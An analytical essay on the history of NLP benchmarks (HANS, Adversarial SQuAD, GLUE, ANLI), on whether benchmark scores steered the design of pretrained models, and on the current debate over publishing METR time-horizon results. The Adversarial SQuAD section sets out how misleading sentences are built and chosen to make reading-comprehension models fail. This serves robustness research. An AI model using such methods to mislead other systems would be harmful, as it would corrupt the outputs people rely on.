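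These clues still appear in newer data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT model trained on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples that GPT-4 wrote.

### HANS: when matching words mislead

Another shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any sentence containing the same words. HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, created from templates, covers three versions of this mistake:

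| Shortcut | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Same words in any order | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Same words in a row | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The shortcut gives the right answer in half of HANS's 30,000 examples and the wrong one in the other half. BERT-Base, which scored 84% on MNLI, got nearly everything right in the first half. In the second half, BERT and three older systems mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT did best of the four overall, but it was wrong every time the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

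Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves of the test, so they were not making the same mistake as the systems.

The training data seem to be largely responsible. In MNLI's training set, 2,158 examples support the word-matching shortcut and only 261 contradict it. BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tests, and when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to its training, it did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. The extra training also helped with some sentence types missing from the added examples, but not with others. MNLI's labelled examples raised BERT's score on MNLI but also taught it a rule that is often false, which the leaderboard could not show.

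The newest model in the HANS study was BERT-Base, so the study doesn't show whether RoBERTa or DeBERTa made the same mistake. This is a common limitation. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) randomly sampled ten 2021 conference papers that analysed pretrained models. Five covered only BERT, and none covered a model released after summer 2019.

### Adversarial SQuAD

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, kept SQuAD's questions unchanged and added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, a program changes "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", picks "Central Park" as a fake answer of roughly the right type, and turns the result into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers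 then correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the true answer.

In the main version, AddSent, the program tries up to five such sentences on each system and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. The average F1 of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, largely because taking the worst of several attempts also counts ordinary mistakes. AddOneSent, which adds one of the sentences at random, is a fairer comparison. People scored 89.2 on it, and the 16 systems averaged about 47.

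All of these systems came before BERT. Three years later, Miller and colleagues ran both versions on the systems in their own study:

| System | SQuAD 1.1 | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 46.2 | 35.8 |
| BiDAF + self-attention + ELMo | 85.9 | 54.7 | 44.3 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 71.1 | 61.3 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Crowdworkers, majority vote of three | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

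The early systems clearly relied on word matching, as Jia and Liang had argued, and systems that scored much better on SQuAD relied on it less. On Jia and Liang's tests, XLNet scored within 3 points of people on AddSent and within 6 on AddOneSent. Bowman complains that researchers kept citing Jia and Liang's 2017 results as though they described current models, even though pretrained systems had since roughly halved the error rate.

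But SQuAD scores predict these results less well than they predict scores on ordinary new text. A version of the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, whose design predates BERT, scored 64.8 on AddSent, better than BERT-Large, although it scored 4.6 points lower on SQuAD. One XLNet variant scored almost the same as XLNet on SQuAD but 7.6 points lower on AddSent.

### GLUE's diagnostic set

GLUE included a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples to check whether high scores reflected wider ability, and SuperGLUE later reused it as an unscored test. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply "I have never seen a hummingbird", though the second does imply the first. The two sentences in a pair differ by only a few words, which limits superficial clues. When Wang and colleagues repeated Gururangan's test with classifiers that saw only one sentence, accuracy was 33% and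 36%, about the same as guessing.

Teams ran their MNLI model on these examples. The metric, R₃, extends the Matthews correlation to three labels. The best system at GLUE's launch scored 0.28. By July 2019 the best score was 0.42, while six language researchers had averaged 0.80 on a sample of 100 examples. Systems had therefore closed

(0.42 − 0.28) / (0.80 − 0.28) ≈ 27%

of the gap on the diagnostic set in the time it took them to close the whole gap on GLUE itself. As Wang and colleagues note in the SuperGLUE paper, systems had improved on double negation but were still near or below chance on some other features, including sentences with "or".

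The comparison is a little unfair to the systems. The human score on GLUE comes from briefly trained crowdworkers, while the human score on the diagnostic set comes from experts. The diagnostic examples are also deliberately unusual, and GLUE's creators meant them for analysing errors, not measuring overall ability. Still, a model that had mastered inference should have scored much higher than 0.42.

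Later models did better on SuperGLUE's version, which has two labels instead of three. BERT-Large scored only 23, but four of the five later leaderboard systems came within 10 points of the human score.

### Are adversarial tests better?

Results like these led some researchers to give up on fixed test sets. The researchers who launched the DynaBench platform in 2020 argued that benchmarks saturate, contain artefacts and encourage overfitting, so they instead asked people to write examples that fool a current model. HellaSwag's filtering program uses a similar idea.

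In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agree that the standard benchmarks were broken but think that building tests from a model's mistakes is the wrong way to fix them. Such a test favors other models that make different mistakes, even if they make just as many. It also tends to leave out whatever the first model does well, so it covers less of the task. Bowman adds that any imperfect model would score zero on a test of only its own errors, and that a careful person could score zero on a test built the same way, because annotators often disagree for good reasons.

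*Adversarial NLI* reports that RoBERTa scored about 43% on the dataset's two hardest rounds, hardly better than a version given only the second sentence of each pair. The same model scored 86% on MNLI. The low score is weak evidence of how well it handles inference in general, because the dataset was built from examples that similar models had got wrong. HANS and AddOneSent are less open to this objection, since their examples were not chosen by running a model on them.

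Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

- A high score should require real skill at the task, across the full range of language in the chosen domain.
- The answers should be correct and unambiguous. In several inference datasets, about 20% of examples are open to more than one reasonable reading.
- The test should be able to detect any difference between systems that matters. A few thousand examples can distinguish 80% from 81%, but distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.
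- The benchmark should not reward systems for harmful social biases.

The four criteria are expensive to meet. The researchers estimated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars. They also believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four.

The first criterion is that a clear gain on a valid benchmark should bring a similar gain on any other reasonable test of the same task and domain. SQuAD 1.1 comes close to meeting it for new Wikipedia questions, where each extra point on the original test went with a gain of 0.92 points on the new one. MNLI does worse, since no one could have predicted from BERT's 84% score that it would fail whenever a subject and object changed places.

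## What simultaneous gains can show about their cause

Within about a year, GPT, BERT and RoBERTa raised scores on tests of grammar, inference, reading comprehension and common sense. For GLUE and SWAG, it is mostly true that a general method produced the gains. Some people infer from this that benchmarks did little to drive progress. Whether they are right depends on how developers chose their methods, which the scores alone don't show.

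### The common-cause argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Scores on many benchmarks rose within a short time.
2. The systems responsible shared one method, pretraining on unlabelled text, and needed only small changes for each test.
3. Separate work on each test would probably not have succeeded on so many tests at once.

If these are true, the shared method probably caused most of the rise. But the benchmarks could still have had a large influence, because developers may have used benchmark scores to find that method.

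Bayes' rule makes the gap in the argument clearer. Let D be the simultaneous rise in scores, G the explanation that developers built a general method without regard to benchmarks, and M the explanation that they chose it partly by benchmark scores. Then

P(M | D) / P(G | D) = [P(D | M) / P(D | G)] × [P(M) / P(G)]

Suppose a third explanation, T, is that separate work on each test caused the rise, and that G, M and T each start with a probability of one third. Suppose the rise had an 80% chance of happening under either G or M, but only 5% under T. After the rise, the probability of T falls to 0.05/1.65, or about 3%, while G and M each end up at about 48%. These numbers are invented, but whenever the rise is equally likely under G and M, it can't help us choose between them.

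The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because many of the tests overlap.

Controlled experiments show more directly that pretraining raised the scores. Peters and colleagues measured a system for each of six tasks with and without ELMo. Adding ELMo reduced the error by between 6% (on the inference dataset SNLI) and 25% (on SQuAD). Little else in each system changed, so ELMo almost certainly caused these gains. But like the argument from timing, these experiments can't show why the researchers built ELMo the way they did.

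### How the cases compare

The table divides each benchmark's rise into three parts. "Earlier kinds of system" includes some that used ELMo. The later gains run to July 2019, or to December 2020 for SuperGLUE.

| Test | Gain with earlier kinds of system | Gain with GPT and BERT | Gain with later models | Aids made for the test | Age of the test when BERT appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 40.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | Networks that match questions to paragraphs | 28 months |
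| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 11.7 | 5.1 | 6.7 | Answer verifiers, a threshold for abstaining | 4 months |
| SWAG | 0 | 27.1 | 3.6 | None known | 2 months |
| GLUE | 0 | 10.5 | 8.0 | Ranking on QNLI, special methods for WNLI | 6 months |
| WNLI | 0 | 0 | 25.3 | A new format, a ranking loss, extra pronoun problems | 6 months |
| CoNLL-2003 (F1) | Not counted | −0.3 | Not counted | None known | 15 years |
| HellaSwag | Not counted | 14.0 | 37.9 | None known | Not yet published |
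| SuperGLUE | Not counted | 21.9 | 20.9 | New formats for WSC | Not yet published |

BERT's 14.0-point lead on HellaSwag is over ESIM with ELMo, but its 21.9-point lead on SuperGLUE is over a program that always gives the most common answer. GLUE's age is a little misleading, because most of its tasks are older than GLUE.

BERT's gains in points vary enormously, from 1.5 on SQuAD 1.1 to 27.1 on SWAG, but points aren't a good way to compare tests with different starting scores. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining distance to 100 that BERT removed:

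(new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

On SQuAD 1.1, BERT gained 1.5 of the 8.3 points left before a perfect score, or 18%. On CoLA, it gained 15.1 of 54.6, or 28%. The share is between 18% and 29% on eight of the eleven tests in the BERT paper. The exceptions are QQP at 6%, QNLI at 42% and SWAG at 66%.

We would expect such similar shares if one improvement raised all the scores, and their similarity is better evidence for a common cause than the number of records BERT set. But the similarity depends partly on the starting point. On MNLI, QQP, QNLI and CoLA, the best earlier system was GPT, so those figures compare two kinds of pretraining. Measured from the best scores before GPT, which Devlin and colleagues also list, BERT's shares on the four tasks are much less even, at 31%, 18%, 59% and 39%. The measure also assumes that a perfect score is possible, and it probably isn't on a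 dataset with unclear labels like QQP.

Pretraining also raised scores on CoNLL-2003, a test of labelling names, so BERT's failure to set a record there is not an exception to the common cause. ELMo had already raised F1 from 90.2 to 92.2, and BERT scored 92.8. The record of 93.1 belonged to a system that used another kind of pretrained, context-dependent word vector.

### What the pattern rules out

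The pattern of gains on GLUE and SWAG is strong evidence against test-specific engineering as the main cause. BERT used nearly the same network for every GLUE task, and GPT was finished before SWAG existed. HellaSwag provides similar evidence. The RoBERTa team chose its pretraining settings using four other datasets, and the model then gained 37.9 points on HellaSwag, a test filtered to be difficult for BERT.

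Task training doesn't explain the difference in scores between old and new systems on these tests either, since both trained on the same labelled examples. Most of the high scores still required that training.

The argument is of little use on SQuAD 1.1, because most of the rise there came before BERT and was not simultaneous with anything.

Gains that occur at the same time can have different causes. The best score on WNLI jumped between May and July 2019, just as XLNet and RoBERTa were raising scores on the rest of GLUE. Most of that jump came from the change of format, which worked about as well with the older BERT, but anyone looking only at the leaderboard would probably have credited better pretraining.

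### How unusual the jumps were

A sudden jump on one benchmark is weak evidence of a breakthrough if such jumps are common. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) compiles results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded benchmark scores.

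For benchmarks with at least five record scores over at least a year, they had a program sort the curves by shape. It sorted 1,079 curves into three groups:

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Bursts are therefore fairly common, and a single burst doesn't need a special explanation, though many at the same time would. Ott and colleagues found only a "slight clustering" of large gains on language tasks around 2018 and 2019. They suggest that language models may have improved sharply in those years while the benchmarks still had room for higher scores.

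That is less dramatic than the history of GLUE and SWAG would lead us to expect. One reason may be the way the study measures a gain. If A is the first score on a benchmark, M the last record and Rᵢ the record at step i, the relative improvement is

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

BERT's share of the total rise in scores depends heavily on when the benchmark started. If we count XLNet's 95.1 as the last record on SQuAD 1.1 and RoBERTa's scores as the last on GLUE and SWAG, BERT's step made up 3% of the rise on SQuAD 1.1 (1.5 of 44.1 points), 42% on GLUE (7.7 of 18.5) and 88% on SWAG (27.1 of 30.7). On a benchmark whose first score came from a pretrained model, the move to pretraining would not appear at all. Researchers started many new language benchmarks in 2018 and 2019, so this could hide a good part of pretraining's effect.

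The data also have large gaps. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that the website had captured only about a third of record results. Their study weakly supports the idea of a broad jump in 2018 and 2019. It also suggests that the best-known benchmarks make the jump look more universal than it was, because people remember the tests on which BERT did very well.

### How developers arrived at pretraining

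If benchmark scores guided the choice of general methods, the papers that led to BERT should contain some sign of it. Each of them compares several designs on labelled tasks:

| Method | Date | What the network learns to do in pretraining | Tests in the published comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Le's LSTMs | November 2015 | Reproduce a text, or predict the next word | IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes, 20 Newsgroups |
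| ULMFiT | January 2018 | Predict the next word | IMDb, TREC-6, AG |
| ELMo | February 2018 | Predict the next and the previous word | SQuAD, SNLI, semantic role labelling |
| GPT | June 2018 | Predict the next word | Eight GLUE tasks, RACE |
| BERT | October 2018 | Predict hidden words, recognise the next passage | MNLI, QNLI, MRPC, SST-2, SQuAD 1.1, CoNLL-2003 |

A published comparison doesn't prove that researchers chose the design because of its scores. They often run such comparisons after they have settled on a method, to explain why it works.

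In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le tried two kinds of pretraining to make LSTMs easier to train on long documents. In one, the network compresses a whole text into a vector and then reproduces the text from it. In the other, it predicts each next word. After either kind, they fine-tuned the network as a classifier.

They began with IMDb, a set of film reviews to be labelled as positive or negative. They write that success there convinced them to try a second sentiment test, so a benchmark score influenced their next step. They also thought it significant that one method did well on all their datasets, because several methods had set the previous records. More than two years before GLUE, researchers were already treating good scores on many tests as a sign of a good method.

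But the scores did not clearly favour the kind of pretraining that later won:

| Error rate (%) | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 13.5 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| Predicting the next word | 7.6 | 21.7 | 15.3 |
| Reproducing the text | 7.2 | 20.3 | 15.6 |

On Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews, pretraining on next-word prediction was worse than no pretraining. Pretraining on text reproduction didn't help either until Dai and Le added unlabelled reviews from elsewhere. The error then fell to 18.6% with IMDb reviews and to 16.7% with millions of Amazon reviews. A team that followed only these scores would probably have continued with text reproduction. But Dai used next-word prediction in a follow-up with two other researchers. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) reports that it was very effective on every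 dataset they tried.

*Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (ULMFiT), by Howard and Ruder (2018), gives clearer reasons for preferring next-word prediction. They argued that predicting words requires many kinds of knowledge about language, and that the text to train on is almost unlimited. They also wanted to copy a practice from computer vision, where researchers train a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tune it for other tasks. ImageNet is also a famous benchmark, so a benchmark did help to inspire pretraining for language. But it was a benchmark for images, and it mattered as training data and as an example of what pretraining could do.

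ULMFiT trains an LSTM on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, continues the training on text from the target task, and then adds a classifier. During the last stage it unfreezes one layer at a time, starting from the top, so that the network doesn't quickly forget what it learned in pretraining. Howard and Ruder tuned most of its settings on IMDb and reused them for other tasks. They also compared ways of training the classifier on IMDb, TREC-6 (sorting questions by type) and AG (sorting news by topic). Three of the results, again as error rates, were:

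| Way of training the classifier | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network at once | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Gradual unfreezing with a cosine learning-rate schedule | 5.70 | 6.38 | 5.29 |
| Complete ULMFiT method | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

A team looking only at AG would have chosen the cosine schedule. Howard and Ruder preferred the version that did well on all three datasets and called it the "only universal method" for that reason.

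This is method selection, which can itself produce simultaneous gains. ULMFiT beat the best earlier systems on six datasets, although its lead on TREC-6 could be due to chance. On the three datasets that were not used in the comparison above, it reduced the error by 2% to 18%. A method chosen by its scores on a few tests therefore also beat earlier systems on others, as a general method developed without benchmarks would have done.

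Peters and colleagues also used scores to choose details of ELMo, such as how to combine the language model's layers. The best place to insert ELMo varied by task. Adding it a second time, after the task network's first layers, raised F1 on SQuAD from 85.1 to 85.6 but lowered it on semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom) from 84.7 to 84.3. The team therefore used different arrangements for different tasks, but these were small test-specific changes to a general method.

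OpenAI's account of its motives for GPT begins with an earlier experiment. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) describes a network trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The researchers wanted to know whether it would learn useful representations as a side effect of modelling language. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A simple classifier on top of the network scored 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, compared with a previous best of 90.2%.

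The question came from curiosity about unsupervised learning, which researchers had long pursued. They learned from the benchmark that the answer was interesting. The benchmark may also have helped them see what to fix, since the network did less well on long documents and on text unlike reviews. GPT was trained on books instead of reviews and used a transformer, which could connect distant words.

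OpenAI writes that it developed GPT as a continuation of this work and used very little tuning. The claim about tuning is plausible, because pretraining took a month on eight graphics processors, which limited how many full-size versions the team could compare. GLUE probably had little influence on GPT's design, because OpenAI announced GPT on 11 June 2018 and must have begun pretraining by about mid-May, within weeks of GLUE's launch. But many of GLUE's component tasks were older and could have influenced the design.

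Radford and colleagues did look at GLUE's leaderboard before they published. They cite it as evidence that nobody knew which kind of pretraining was best, since different methods led on different tasks. One of their own comparisons also suggests that they weren't simply maximising the average. During fine-tuning, GPT kept practising word prediction alongside the task, maximising

log P(correct labels) + 0.5 × log P(text)

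GPT averaged 75.0 over eight GLUE tasks without the auxiliary language-modeling term in its fine-tuning loss, and 74.7 with it. Radford and colleagues kept the term and pointed out that it helped on QQP and the inference tasks. A team that cared only about the average would have dropped it, though they may have run this comparison after the design was final.

Devlin and colleagues justify both of BERT's pretraining tasks partly by what the finished model would have to do. The first task is predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. They argue that reading only from left to right could be "very harmful" for question answering, where both sides matter. They added the second task, next sentence prediction, with question answering and natural language inference in mind. The idea of hiding words, though, came from the Cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that Wilson Taylor described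 in 1953.

Question answering and inference were prominent in 2018 largely because of SQuAD, SNLI and MNLI, so benchmarks probably influenced BERT's design somewhat. But Google also had practical reasons to care about question answering, and the researchers could have made the same argument without a leaderboard.

These accounts suggest that benchmarks influenced the details of pretraining more than the basic idea. Howard and Ruder were following an example from computer vision, and OpenAI was following up a surprising result. Good scores then encouraged researchers to continue and helped them choose layers, training schedules and settings. This judgement is tentative because papers mostly describe the methods that worked, while selection would be easiest to see in the methods that developers dropped.

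Even a small influence on details could add up over several generations of models. Without any labelled tests, researchers would also have found it hard to tell that pretraining on text was producing something useful. But they depended less on any one test. If GLUE had never existed, OpenAI and Google could still have used SQuAD, SNLI, RACE and many other datasets.

### The missing comparison

To measure how much benchmarks contributed, we would want to compare two similar language abilities over the same years, one with a popular public benchmark and one without. If both improved equally, the benchmark probably did little to speed up progress specifically on the ability it tested. The papers on ULMFiT, ELMo, GPT and BERT don't make this comparison, and we can't make it with Ott and colleagues' data, because every task in their data has a benchmark.

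Researchers could make part of the comparison now by writing a test for an ability that nobody was measuring in 2018 and running saved copies of models from 2015 to 2020 on it. Miller and colleagues did something similar when they ran old SQuAD systems on questions about Amazon reviews. They found that gains carried over to a kind of text that had no leaderboard, but the ability they tested, answering questions about a passage, had one of the most popular leaderboards in the field.

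Even if the two abilities were perfectly matched, comparing them would underestimate the benchmarks' influence, because methods chosen by benchmark scores can improve both. Suppose the ability with a benchmark improved by 30 points and the other by 25, and 10 points of each gain came from general methods that developers had chosen by benchmark scores. Benchmarks then contributed 15 points to the first ability, but the difference between the two gains is only 5. The more general the chosen methods are, the more this comparison underestimates the effect of selecting them by benchmark scores.

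A better experiment would vary how developers choose between methods. Two teams could start with the same training text, computing budget and list of methods. One would choose by benchmark scores, and the other only by how well each model predicts new text. Researchers would then score both teams' models on tests that neither team had seen.

The second team might do reasonably well, because OpenAI observed in 2018 that models that predicted words better usually scored better on other tasks too. Larger versions of BERT also improved at both. But prediction scores are little help in choosing between methods that predict different things, such as GPT, which predicts the next word, and BERT, which predicts hidden words. Such choices were among the most important of the period, and benchmark scores would have been hardest to replace in making them.

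## How far the case bears on today's dispute over publishing benchmarks

Some of the best-known tests of AI capabilities now come from people who worry about where those capabilities will lead, and a few of these people have begun to doubt that publishing the results is wise. Much of the argument concerns one graph from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The graph shows the "time horizon" of leading models growing exponentially since 2019.

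METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

### The argument over METR's graph

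*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, an essay from June 2026, argues that METR's graph helps cause the progress it measures. Its author once wrote a task for METR and is now "less proud" of such work. The main evidence is a list of people who have cited the graph. In November 2025 an OpenAI employee joked that stock markets depended on it. In January 2026 two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia used METR's doubling time to argue that long-running AI agents were the exponential trend to bet on. The author infers that the graph has probably brought more venture funding into AI.

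The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore called this "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker invested enough to keep up with the curve. If AI works the same way, the graph could speed up progress without any company training on METR's tasks. The author suspects that companies also try to raise their models' time horizons directly, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

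A METR researcher had answered a similar worry earlier, when the best models could do tasks about two hours long. If faster progress were the graph's main effect, the researcher wrote, companies would ask METR how to make models better at acting on their own. Business customers would also choose models by time horizon, and company plans would set targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter. Chipmakers could plan for the next step of Moore's law, but planning for the next time horizon is much harder. The researcher also thought that AI companies were already aiming to automate AI research, so the graph's main effect was that the public learned what the companies believed.

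This is a good reply to the claim that companies use the graph to guide their decisions. It is less convincing about investors, who can respond to a trend without asking METR anything. The graph could also do some harm even if that is not its main effect.

A researcher at an AI company said in the same discussion that outsiders exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks, and that most people choosing between two models don't know the scores. The researcher wrote that the company had its own reasons, unrelated to METR's benchmark, to work on long tasks and on AI research. But companies do care enough to report many scores. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between 2022 and 2025. This reporting could be mostly marketing, and we can't tell from it whether the scores changed what anyone built.

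Paul Christiano argued in 2023 for sharing information about AI capabilities in general, when METR was still a team within the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded. He accepted that such information could attract investment and speed up AI. But he thought the greatest danger in the next few years was that AI would take society by surprise, and that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms.

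Christiano also expected to recover some of the lost time. If better agent software brought AI forward by one day now, he guessed that progress would be half a day slower later because developers would already have made the easiest improvements, leaving a net loss of half a day. He found anything from zero to 0.9 days of recovery plausible. One reader worried that companies would compete for the best score on tests made by Christiano's colleagues, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task, without separate results for each model.

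The same considerations came up in February 2026, when Guthmann asked in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (2026) whether benchmarking does more good than harm. Guthmann listed better forecasts, earlier warnings and tools for verifying treaties as benefits, and faster development as a harm. People who replied added that a benchmark gives companies a clear target to race towards and a better way to measure their own progress. One doubted that powerful people would act on a worrying result, and much of the benefit would be lost if they didn't.

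BERT, GLUE and SQuAD do not appear in any of these arguments. The main historical comparison is Moore's law, but it concerns an industry that coordinated its investments around a schedule. The language benchmarks of 2018 to 2020 are closer in subject to today's dispute, and their developers left a detailed public record.

### Which claims the earlier record can test

Each of the main claims corresponds to a kind of steering described at the start:

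| Claim today | Kind of steering | Evidence from 2018 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can raise scores by training on similar tasks | Task training | Strong, from controlled experiments |
| Benchmarks help developers choose what works | Method selection | Moderate, from published comparisons of designs |
| The graph attracts money to AI | Attention and investment | Very weak, with no record of what companies would otherwise have spent |

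Test-specific engineering plays little part in the present dispute.

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, explains how training on particular tasks could raise a model's estimated time horizon. The best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, but METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. Published descriptions show that most of them involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning. A company could pay a contractor to write similar tasks and train on them, and one or two extra successes would raise the estimate noticeably. The post argues that companies already had other reasons to train on these subjects, so the benchmark measures what they were working on anyway. It doesn't accuse them of doing so to improve their METR results.

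The earlier record supports the mechanism. Training on MNLI raised BERT's score on the related RTE task by ten points, but did little for its scores on grammar or film reviews. By analogy, practice on cybersecurity contests should raise a model's time horizon by more than it raises general ability. That would only partly reassure critics of the graph, because software engineering and AI research are among the abilities they least want to see improve faster.

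The effect of benchmarks on which methods developers choose is harder to judge. The developers of the earlier models could usually have used another test if one had been missing, so a new benchmark should matter most when it measures something that no existing test does.

By that standard, the time horizon may add little for developers. *How to game the METR plot* reports that overall accuracy and task lengths are enough to recover the exponential trend. A company choosing between two versions of a model could use the percentage of tasks each completes. METR's tasks might still help with that choice, but converting the results into hours would not.

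Converting scores into time horizons probably matters more to the public. One reader of the post compared GPT-5, which completed about 70% of the tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5, which completed about 75%. That five-point difference corresponds to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes. An investor is likely to find the doubling more exciting, although both comparisons describe the same results.

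It is much harder to show that the excitement changed anyone's spending. *How to game the METR plot* cites anecdotes suggesting that it did, but disclaims knowledge of what happened in boardrooms. We also don't know how much less companies would have invested in reading comprehension without SQuAD's leaderboard and the headlines about it.

Publicity can go further than the measurement justifies. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people it timed was too small and unrepresentative. SQuAD's human score had similar weaknesses, but the results still made headlines.

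### The faster trend began before the graph

The order of events gives a better test. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, recalls that his colleague Ben West drew the first version of the time-horizon graph in December 2024. It covered only that year's models, whose time horizons were doubling about every four months. The team then added older models and found that the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months.

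METR published the graph in March 2025, so it can't have started the faster trend. It could have accelerated progress further, but there is little sign of that. Rein's low-confidence guess is that the four-month trend has simply continued. A researcher writing for METR (2026) put the growth in the nine months after publication at about sixfold. A four-month doubling time predicts

2^(9/4) ≈ 4.8

The difference looks large, but the estimates are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

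*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, offers another explanation for the pace. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and links the increase to spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

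This argument from timing is weaker than the one about SWAG, which came too late to influence GPT. AI companies have released many models since METR published its graph. Progress might have slowed without the graph, and any money the graph attracted could take years to turn into data centres and better models.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI has built a tool that helps to separate general progress from work on particular tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

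σ(αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty and αᵦ controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer program finds the values that best fit the known scores. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The scale sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, the pronoun test from 2019, at zero, with α set to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which predicts a WinoGrande score of σ(1.60), or about 83%. Its actual score was 87.5%. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 predicts a score of 93%. WinoGrande can barely separate two models that are far apart on harder tests, which is why Ho and colleagues combine benchmarks of different difficulty.

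Their capability number explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks that share enough models with METR's data. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, which the fitted relationship converts into a yearly growth factor of

e^(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6

for the time horizon, or a doubling about every four months. This agrees with Rein's figure, although it is not independent evidence, because Ho and colleagues used METR's data to fit the relationship.

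Models that do well on other benchmarks also tend to have long time horizons, as we would expect if general improvements caused most of the progress. But as with GLUE, developers might have found those improvements by watching benchmark scores.

Claude models do better than the scale predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different abilities. Benchmarks could have influenced those priorities, but so could customers who pay for help with programming.

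Researchers could use the scale to look for direct effects of METR's graph. If developers began aiming at METR's tasks after March 2025, later models should have longer time horizons than their general capability predicts. Ho and colleagues did not make this comparison, since they split models at random rather than by date to check their fit. The comparison would miss any effect of extra investment that raised both general capability and the time horizon.

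### What predicts saturation

Another way to look for steering is to ask whether popular benchmarks saturate sooner. Akhtar and colleagues compared 60 benchmarks using an index that runs from 0 to 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, measured in standard errors. An index near 1 means the top systems are too close to tell apart.

Benchmarks that researchers cited more often had higher values, but mostly because they were older. Once Akhtar and colleagues allowed for age, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The correlation with how often a benchmark appeared in companies' reports was only 0.05. These results are weak evidence against a strong effect of popularity, because the study included few benchmarks that companies ignored. Many qualified because at least five company reports used them.

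Age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, but even its effect was modest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant in this simple comparison. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising for a fixed test until the top scores converge. But older benchmarks have also been used to test more generations of models, which have generally improved, so the scores would converge even if nobody had optimised for those tests. The study can't separate these explanations.

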